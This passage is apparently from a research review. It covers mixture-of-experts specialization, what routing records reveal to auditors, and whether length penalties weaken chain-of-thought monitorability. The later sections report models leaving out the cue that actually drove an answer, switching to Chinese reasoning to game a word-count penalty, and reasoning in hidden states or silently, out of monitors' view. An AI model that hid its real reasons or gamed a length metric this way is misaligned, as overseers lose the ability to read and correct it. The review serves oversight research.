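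They suggest that auditors could use the groups to notice suspicious behavior, such as a model using creative-writing experts to answer a math question, and that developers could switch off experts for dangerous subjects. They tested neither idea, and an expert that is used more often for one topic is not necessarily understandable.

### Training without balancing

Removing the balancing loss altogether would not be an easy way to get specialized experts. The OLMoE paper compares a model trained with the loss to one trained without it. The model trained with the loss soon predicted both training text and new text better, with the balancing term excluded from the training loss for the comparison. In the other model, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert and later began to use a second, leaving the rest almost unused.

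OLMoE used micro-batch balancing, a form of the loss that discourages specialization, and did better with it than without it. Its developers still consider it important to find a way to train without the loss, because forcing the model to use all its experts about equally could keep them from specializing.

Finetuning gave the opposite result. Guo, Lu and colleagues found that models finetuned with no balancing loss did better than models finetuned with only the standard one. This is probably because the experts are already trained when finetuning starts, so collapse is less of a danger. The text for a single task is also narrow, like the batch that contained only code, so balancing it would spread one topic over experts trained on others. Developers who finetune an MoE model with the usual loss could therefore weaken specialization that an auditor had found in the original.

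## What do the experts in released models specialize in?

Since the first large MoE models, researchers have tried to find out what experts learn, and their answers have depended heavily on whether they looked at topics, words, features or neurons.

### Topics or tokens?

Early studies found little sign of experts in particular subjects. *ST-MoE* (2022) describes experts for numbers, proper names, and conjunctions and articles. It found no experts for particular languages, even in a model trained on many languages.

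*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examines whether any of the experts in Mixtral-8x7B specialize in fields such as biology or philosophy. It reports how often the router selected each expert for different kinds of documents in the first, middle and last layers. The frequencies were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of artificial math problems. The router seemed to respond more to syntax than to subject, and always sent the spaces that indent code to the same experts. In the middle layer, neighboring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance.

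*OpenMoE* (2024) concluded that routing in its model depended mainly on the token itself rather than its context. The suffix "ed" went to the same few experts in "preferred" and "led". The router tended to send "have", "has" and "had" to one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" to another. An expert that seemed to specialize in code and math turned out to specialize in equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. These routing patterns formed very early in training and then hardly changed.

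The OpenMoE paper reports the same pattern in a DeepSeek model but not in Mixtral. It suggests that Mixtral's developers made its experts from copies of a trained dense model. If so, the experts would have started out alike, and the router's input would already have carried information about meaning.

The developers of OLMoE reported the opposite of the Mixtral result, with documents from different domains using clearly different experts.

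Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models and layers. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) found that context affects routing, and that its influence grows with the number of experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about coding. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two uses activated many of the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's routing did not respond to context because the model had not been trained for long enough.

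*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measured how well the token alone predicts which experts the router selects. The average F1 score in gpt-oss-20b was 0.47 in layer 4 and 0.30 in layer 12. In layer 11 of OLMoE it was 0.56. So OpenMoE's conclusion is partly right for some models, especially in their early layers, but the token leaves much of the routing unexplained.

### Why similar tokens share experts

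Wang and colleagues argue that experts appear to specialize because the model already represents different kinds of text differently. As described earlier, a router scores expert i by multiplying a learned vector rᵢ with the token's vector h. For two tokens, the difference in score is

rᵢ·h₁ − rᵢ·h₂ = rᵢ·(h₁ − h₂)

If the two vectors are close together, this difference is small for every expert, so the tokens get similar scores. Tokens whose vectors are far apart can also get similar scores, and the scores are identical if h₁ − h₂ is at right angles to every rᵢ. Wang and colleagues found that in five released models, similar vectors got similar scores and dissimilar vectors sometimes did too.

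Similar scores also don't guarantee that the router selects the same experts. If two experts score 0.501 and 0.499 for the last place, a tiny change can swap them. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 directions (out of 2,048) along which the router's inputs varied most. The first-choice expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth choice changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. An auditor should therefore not draw strong conclusions from a token being sent to its lowest-ranked expert.

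This account explains why researchers can find experts that favor certain domains without finding experts that match human categories. Math text and ordinary web text have different vectors on average, so they tend to use different experts. But training doesn't separately push the router to group texts the way people would.

To test finer distinctions, Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition math questions. They ran each solution through three MoE models and listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80 percent of the selections. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

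The experts chosen for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60 percent, roughly the same as for one model's solutions to different questions. The overlap was much higher for two solutions to the same question by the same model. Changing which model wrote the solution therefore affected the choice of experts about as much as changing the question did. But all the texts were solutions to math problems, so this test cannot show whether different experts are used for math and law.

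### Many features for each expert

Counting topics can miss specialization if each expert handles narrow features from many topics. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization, by analogy with features that share dimensions. A layer has far fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert must handle several. They asked whether the kinds of text that share an expert are related.

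Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break down the residual stream into latents before it reached the router. For each expert, they looked for the latents that contributed most to its selection. In a layer that uses four experts per token, an expert is selected if its score exceeds the fourth-highest score among the other experts. They estimated how much each latent raised an expert's score relative to this threshold. They gave priority to latents that raised it mainly on tokens the expert received, and assigned each latent to at most one expert.

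They then had a language model describe the latents and grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single domain, they reasoned, its 20 most important latents should all fall into one cluster. If the latents were random and the clusters equally large, they should fall into

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's latents were therefore more closely related than random ones, but still varied widely. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

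These numbers are good evidence against experts with one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against experts with a broad topic. A medical expert could have latents for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration, which might fall into three or four of the 50 clusters. The figure for random latents is also probably too high, since clusters of unequal size would lower it.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why unrelated features might share an expert. The first is that features that rarely occur together interfere less, as in the toy models of superposition. The second is that a load-balancing loss applied to small batches spreads each topic over many experts. They did not train models to test either explanation.

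Experts were easier to explain when an explanation could include several unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples grouped by latent. Some contained tokens that the router had sent to the expert being explained, and others contained tokens that activated the same latent but were not sent to that expert. The model described when the router selects the expert, and a second model used the description to judge whether new passages contained tokens routed to that expert, as 15 percent of them did.

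| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels based on the expert's largest effects | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions based on latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row uses the method of Herbst and colleagues. Most of their labels scored above 0.8 in their own test, an easier one in which half of the passages were positive.

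Even the best descriptions were far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, they identified 64 percent of the positive passages, but more than half of the passages they flagged were false positives. The judging model does not seem to be the main problem, since on 150 examples it agreed with human raters 86 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

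Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's topic test on gpt-oss-20b, using 16 kinds of text. A few experts received much more GitHub code or arXiv text than its share of the collection would predict. Most experts received about as much of each kind of text as predicted, or less.

### One main expert for many features

Routing shows what an expert receives, but not what it contributes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, therefore trained SAEs on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, so the activation of an active latent is also a sum:

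fᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ·uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here gⱼ is the routing weight of expert j, uⱼ is its output, wᵢ is the direction from which the SAE reads latent i, and bᵢ is a constant. Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and −0.5, Zhuo and colleagues ignore the negative value and assign 75 percent to the first expert and 25 percent to the second. They average these shares over all tokens where the latent is active, and call an expert dominant for that latent if its average share is at least 20 percent.

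| Number of dominant experts | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| One | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Three or more | 3.1% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

Most latents therefore had exactly one dominant expert. However, an expert that supplied only a fifth of a latent's activation would count as dominant, even if many others supplied the rest.

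Contributions on individual tokens were also concentrated. At layer 30, the largest contributor to an active latent supplied 51 percent on average, although the router gave its top expert only 23 percent of the weight. The largest contributor can change from token to token, so this figure does not prove that a latent always depends on the same expert, but together with the table it suggests that many features depend mainly on one or two experts.

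The same results show that each expert contributes to many features. Each SAE had about a million latents, and at layer 30 an expert was dominant for roughly 9,000 of them on average. Two experts rarely dominated the same latents. About 40 percent of expert pairs at that layer had no dominated latents in common, and where the overlap was large, the experts usually had related roles.

To see what these roles were, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 latents per expert at layer 30. The model then gave each expert a label based on the most frequent words in those descriptions. Some of the labels name one clear subject:

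- Java and Android programming
- coordinate and Euclidean geometry
- physical geography and weather

Others combine unrelated ones:

- coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness
- Python competitive programming and Star Wars
- Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics

GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 labels into broad groups. The largest were computing (28 experts), text form (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). Text form includes punctuation, page layout and corrupted characters. A test based only on academic subjects would miss the text-form experts, which may be one reason early studies found so little specialization.

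A further test supported the Java label. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7 percent of the expert's sampled latents were about Java development, compared with 1.9 percent of latents from other experts. For an expert in arithmetic and polynomials, the figures were 59.1 and 6.7 percent. Zhuo and colleagues ran this test on only four experts, and GPT-5.5 had also written the latent descriptions it judged.

Latents also captured roles that lists of tokens missed. For example, the expert for algorithms and fitness was dominant for a latent active only on the symbol `<=` in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. But the labels depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the layer's output, and at layer 30 it missed 25 percent of the variation.

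### Subjects at the level of neurons

If experts mix subjects, the neurons inside them may still separate them. Zhou and colleagues, who found such neurons in experts that served several subjects, measured how consistently a model uses the same neurons for a domain. For each neuron they calculated

√(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron writes to the output. The sum runs over all tokens in the sample. A neuron gets a high score if it adds a lot to the layer's output, and its score does not increase on tokens that skip its expert.

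The researchers collected text about math, medicine and code, along with chat and Chinese text, and split each collection in half. Then, in each layer of six MoE models, they found the 6.25 percent of neurons with the highest scores.

| Samples compared | Overlap between important neurons |
|---|---|
| Same domain | 58–74% |
| Different domains | 15–24% |
| Expected by chance | about 6% |

The overlap between domains was well above chance, so the models also used some neurons for several subjects.

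Routing alone could produce some of this pattern, because texts that use the same experts also use the same neurons. To check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap to expect if each expert kept its number of important neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The actual overlap between samples from the same domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples shared important neurons within each expert as well as important experts.

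The format of the text also had a large effect. Multiple-choice questions and written answers in the same domain shared only about 35 percent of their important neurons, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format. An auditor who compared medical exam questions with ordinary code could therefore conclude that certain neurons handle medicine when they actually handle multiple-choice questions.

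The model also seems to depend on these neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest scores across 11 domains, and the model solved only 4.0 percent of the problems in a Python test. It solved 66.8 percent when they chose which half to keep using only five domains in which the model writes answers. Both versions had the same number of neurons, so the difference came from which ones remained.

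### How one model could show all of these patterns

Experts can have mixed roles even if every feature has one main expert. Consider an invented layer with three experts and six features:

| Expert | Features it mainly produces |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drug names (medicine), loops (code) |
| 2 | Anatomy (medicine), contract clauses (law) |
| 3 | Import statements (code), court names (law) |

Using their methods, Zhuo and colleagues would find one dominant expert for every feature, and Lasy and colleagues would find unrelated features in every expert. If each feature had its own neurons, Zhou and colleagues would find different neurons for medicine, code and law. If each expert had thousands of features instead of two, every expert might receive some text from every subject, and a topic test like Mixtral's could detect almost no specialization.

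Some experts in released models are more specialized than others. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were important for only one of the kinds of text they studied, and identified the experts that held a disproportionate number of them. For a given kind of text, 13 to 23 percent of experts held 66 to 83 percent of these neurons. The router also selected those experts more often for that kind of text than for other text. Their share of selections was 26 percentage points higher in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 14 points higher in OLMoE, and only 4 points higher in an older Qwen model. A model can therefore have clear domain preferences even when most of its experts serve several domains.

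In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested whether the experts in six models divided the space of token vectors among themselves. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that captured most of the variation in the tokens it received. They measured how far apart these sets of directions were for different experts, then divided this by how much the directions varied between groups of similar tokens within one expert. A ratio well above 1 would mean that each expert had its own region of the space.

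The median ratio was 0.97, and the ratio never exceeded 1.06. By this measure, the inputs to two experts differed about as much as different parts of one expert's input. This is evidence against each expert covering a separate region, and is consistent with each receiving a varied mixture of tokens.

The router still chose experts that suited each token, even though the experts' inputs overlapped. Tian and colleagues measured how much of a token's vector lay outside the directions of its selected experts. This remainder was typically 28 percent larger when they substituted another set of experts that were about equally busy.

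Tian and colleagues also tested whether a token's lower-ranked experts were redundant by adding its selected experts one at a time, in order of score, in three of the models. Adding the next expert improved predictions in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts with similar inputs can still do different things with them, so an auditor should not conclude from overlapping inputs that an expert is unnecessary. For the same reason, overlapping inputs are consistent with the mostly separate outputs that Zhuo and colleagues found.

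### Where the studies still conflict

Lasy and colleagues emphasize how mixed experts are, while Zhuo and colleagues emphasize how specialized they are. Both can be right, as the invented layer shows, but the studies also differ in ways that make their results hard to compare.

| Study | What it measured | Models | Experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that affect routing | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | 32, 64 |
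| Zhuo and colleagues | Features in the experts' combined output | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 |

A layer with 128 experts can divide its work more finely than one with 32, so Qwen3's experts may really be more specialized. Its developers also used global balancing, which seems to allow more specialization than the micro-batch balancing used for OLMoE. Either difference could explain the stronger domain preferences that Zhou and colleagues found in Qwen3.

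The two studies also gave their labeling models different instructions. Lasy and colleagues instructed theirs to keep clearly distinct uses of an expert separate, which tends to produce long descriptions of several roles. Zhuo and colleagues limited labels to nine words and instructed their model to focus on the most frequent words, saying it could ignore the rest. This tends to produce short labels that leave out minor roles. A Java expert might look much less specialized under the first approach.

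The choice of layer may also matter. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar concentration of features in all three layers they studied, but they labeled the experts in only one. Lasy and colleagues counted clusters in the deepest layer they had tested in each model. Applying both methods to the same layer of the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods, but neither study did this.

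### What routing records can and cannot show

A routing record lists which experts the router selected for each token in each layer, and often their weights. Recording this takes much less compute than training an SAE. An auditor could use the record to see whether some experts are almost unused, whether two collections of text use different experts, and which experts to test by ablation. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which switching off a small group of experts turned a model's refusals on or off. They point out that this shows the experts take part in refusals but doesn't rule out that they do other things too.

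Routing records could also help identify unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in ordinary text and found that routers gave their top-ranked expert a lower probability. They did not test whether this drop would help detect a jailbreak or other deliberate attack written in normal language.

Knowing that a layer used one particular expert reveals little about what the model is doing. In the invented layer, expert 1 could be used because a text contains a drug name or because it contains a loop. The combination of experts is more informative, because only medical text would use both experts 1 and 2. A layer that uses 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 possible combinations, and one that uses 8 of 128 has about 1.4 trillion. This is why Lasy and colleagues suggest studying groups of experts, or a token's path through several layers, instead of single experts.

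Detailed routing records may even reveal the user's prompt. Wang and colleagues cite security research that treats expert selections as a possible leak of private information, because they depend on what the user wrote. If prompts could be recovered from routing records, developers could not treat those records as anonymous. Recovering a prompt would still not explain why the model responded as it did.

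Routing records that cover only the prompt can be misleading. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model was reading them. Routing diverged only when the model began to write. Wang and colleagues also removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, keeping those that the model had used most on one short paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts but much more on responses, so a test on prompts alone would have made the removed experts seem unimportant.

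Routing records also don't show how the work inside an expert changes during training. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons in successive saved versions of OLMoE by importance. The rankings for the first and last versions from pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34. The rankings sometimes changed substantially even when no more than 5 percent of the routing had moved to other experts. If a developer trains a model further, an auditor's old explanation of an expert may therefore no longer hold, even if the expert still receives the same tokens.

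Finally, an expert's influence depends on its output as well as its routing weight. An expert with a small weight can have a large effect if its output is strong, and a heavily weighted one may add little to the feature that an auditor cares about. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need the experts' outputs as well as the routing record. If the auditor also had an SAE for the layer, they could calculate each expert's contribution to a feature, as Zhuo and colleagues did.

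## Do token budgets make written reasoning harder to follow?

Auditors can also learn about a model by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. This doesn't require recording any activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking the CoT for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

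A model writes one token at a time, and each requires another pass through the network, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take roughly ten times as long to write as 1,000. Developers therefore often train models to reason in fewer tokens.

### What a length penalty rewards

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. A simple reward with a length penalty is

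reward = c − αn

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, n is the number of tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.0001, a right answer earns 0.6 after 4,000 tokens and 0.9 after 1,000.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts α, dropping m tokens raises the expected reward when it lowers the probability of a right answer by less than αm. With α = 0.0001, dropping 100 tokens raises the expected reward if accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. The model could therefore drop restatements of the question, definitions of its abbreviations, and connecting words that only a reader needs. It could also leave out the real reason for an answer, such as a hint in the prompt, if the hint has the same effect whether or not the model mentions it. It would keep calculations that it can't do without writing them down.

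Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods that developers use:

| Method | Reward | When the pressure to shorten stops |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 1 for a right answer within a fixed limit, otherwise 0 | When the response fits the limit |
| L1 (unrelated to the L1 penalty on activations) | 1 for a right answer, minus a penalty for missing a target length in either direction | At the target length |
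| Group length penalty (GLP) | 1 for a right answer, adjusted for length relative to other attempts at the same problem | Not while attempts differ in length |

The adjustment in GLP is proportional to

0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If three right answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If later attempts have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, the 1,000-token answer gets 0 instead of 0.5. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for being short.

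### Short, legible and faithful

Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Neither property depends directly on length. Suppose a model chooses option D on a medical question only because the prompt mentions that most doctors choose it:

| Written reasoning | Short | Legible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most doctors choose D, so I will too." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
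| "maj D → D" | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| A page of clear clinical arguments for D | No | Yes | No |

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) add a fourth property, coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader needs to reach the answer. They had a language model score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Reasoning in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. They tested the scoring by damaging good examples. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense words cut legibility to between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum, while deleting steps mostly lowered coverage.

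They then scored five reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility was between 97.3 and 99.9 percent of the maximum, and average coverage between 95.3 and 99.4 percent. The few deductions for legibility were mostly for circular or convoluted text, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Illegible reasoning was rare in these models from 2025, at least as scored by a language model. The study did not compare models trained with and without length penalties.

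Shortening reasoning seems easier than making it more faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness and efficiency separately. Finetuning for efficiency significantly reduced token use, while finetuning for faithfulness improved faithfulness only modestly.

### Evidence on legibility

There seems to be no published experiment that varies a length penalty on reasoning and then tests how well people can follow the text. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran the closest one in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, using descriptions of events instead of reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured data into English sentences. The model could produce longer or shorter wordings, for example by including or omitting the optional word "that". People use both, and tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict.

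Without a length penalty, training runs ended up choosing the shorter wording anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time. With any penalty, all runs chose it almost every time. The preference spread to phrases with "that" which were not in the training data, but to only one of four less similar constructions. Developers often also penalize a model for moving away from its original wording, and adding this penalty made the shift more gradual.

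A length penalty can therefore make a model write more densely even if it isn't told to. But omitting "that" makes a sentence only slightly harder to read, and Clark and colleagues did not test readers.

Clark and colleagues also studied current models' conversations, code sessions and essays, and found that certain features that slow readers down were more common there than in human writing. These included rare word combinations and nonliving subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In the Olmo family, such features were more common in the reasoning model than in the versions without reasoning training. They suspect that rewarding right answers but not clarity favors dense text. But the trend is reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

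Length penalties can also affect which language a model reasons in. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which models exploited a penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple program that uses spaces to separate words counts far fewer. An auditor who reads only English couldn't follow the reasoning.

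Long reasoning can be hard to follow too. In *CLORE*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that training a model only for right answers, with no length penalty, made it repeat itself more. They argue that length penalties control how much a model writes but not what it writes. They use a second language model to edit the first model's correct attempts, deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything after the solution. They then train the first model to prefer the edited versions.

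Language models used as judges found less illegible or irrelevant text after this training. The effect on accuracy was mixed. These are averages over five math tests for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained with two methods that limit length:

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 2,723 | 50.3% |
| ThinkPrune with CLORE | 2,302 | 52.1% |
| DAPO | 2,461 | 53.0% |
| DAPO with CLORE | 1,966 | 51.3% |

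These results suggest that developers can make reasoning both shorter and more legible if they choose what to delete. They do not show whether ordinary length penalties make text less legible.

### Evidence on faithfulness

The evidence on faithfulness is better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used each of the three methods to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition math problems. They ran the L1 versions with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 settings in all.

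To measure faithfulness, they tested whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The observer, another language model, saw the model's prediction for one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It then had to guess the model's prediction for a similar patient, first without the model's reasoning about the first patient and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

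If the reasoning raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. Scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the effect varied widely:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

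Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than missing information. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time, an observer with a perfect explanation can still guess its answer correctly at most 60 percent of the time. Across the 15 settings, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length.

The diabetes task shows how this can mislead an auditor. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1 percent of the others, and its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it also predicted diabetes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning was still readable and correctly emphasized glucose as the main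 factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the score fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

Some information did disappear. When the model answered the two cases differently, its reasoning about the first tended to mislead the observer, and training made this worse by 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings.

A second test measured monitorability, here meaning whether someone who reads only the reasoning can tell that a cue changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took the method from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues (2025). Some cues revealed the user's opinions. Others were sentences in medical questions claiming that most doctors or colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. The monitor was a language model, and a perfect score was 1.

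When the cue was the user's opinion, no setting lowered the score by more than 0.08, even though the settings cut the text by up to 70 percent. Most settings also had little effect on the score in the medical test. But the 512-token target lowered that score by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B.

The scores depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning, not on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune training, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. An auditor therefore can't judge the risk from the length of a released model's reasoning without knowing how much that model wrote before length training.

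The shortened reasoning hid the medical cues in two ways. Among responses in which Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the share that did not mention the cue rose from 6 to 40 percent. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument rose from 11 to 37 percent. In both cases, a reader could follow the text and still miss why the model had chosen the answer.

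Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied small models trained on math and did not test long tasks in which a model uses tools. They cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, and MacDermott and colleagues, who found no consistent effect.

### What can a model cut safely?

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, mostly because models write more when they struggle. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) controls for this by comparing attempts that followed the same plan. Wang and Reid had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired attempts by the same model where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Two language models checked that the plans matched.

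On a set of competition math problems, the longer attempts had the following advantage:

| Models | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 |
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 |
| 5 models without reasoning training | +0.4 |

On easier word problems, extra text helped some models without reasoning training more, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B. But for most reasoning models, it made almost no difference once the plan was fixed.

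Wang and Reid then had a language model label the extra text without showing it which attempts were right. Restating or elaborating on a point was no more common when the longer attempt was the correct one than when the shorter one was, but checking a result was more common, both in the DeepSeek models and in the independently trained ones. A length penalty could therefore remove restatements with little loss of accuracy, but removing checks is riskier.

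Text that does not improve accuracy may still help an auditor. For example, a restatement can remind a reader what a symbol means or why a step follows. Wang and Reid did not measure how well people understood the two versions. The models also wrote the shorter attempts naturally, so the results do not show what happens when training makes reasoning shorter than its usual range.

Clear wording may even help models. In another experiment, when Wang and Reid gave models reasoning rewritten with the same steps but more words, accuracy usually rose by 1 to 4 points. In a related test, padding concise reasoning to the same length with irrelevant text brought little or no benefit.

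### Reasoning in hidden states

A model could also save tokens by reasoning without words. An ordinary language model turns its final vector into a single token at each step, then reads that token as its next input. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed a method called Coconut, in which the model skips the token for some steps and uses the vector as its next input. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. The model can therefore pass on much more information at each of these steps, but they leave no text to read.

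Emmons and colleagues list this kind of reasoning among the changes that could end chain-of-thought monitoring. Auditors would then have to rely on tools that read activations, such as natural language autoencoders.

The role of hidden-state reasoning in the leading models of 2026 is unclear. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. The technique could involve reasoning in hidden states, but Marcus does not describe how it works.

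Models that reason in words can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with math problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about 6 minutes.

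In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Neither their abstract nor the introduction to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions token budgets. But token budgets and weakening monitorability could reinforce each other. Under a length penalty, a model can drop any step it can do without writing it down, so the same penalty could remove more useful text from GPT-6 Astra than from the small models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained.
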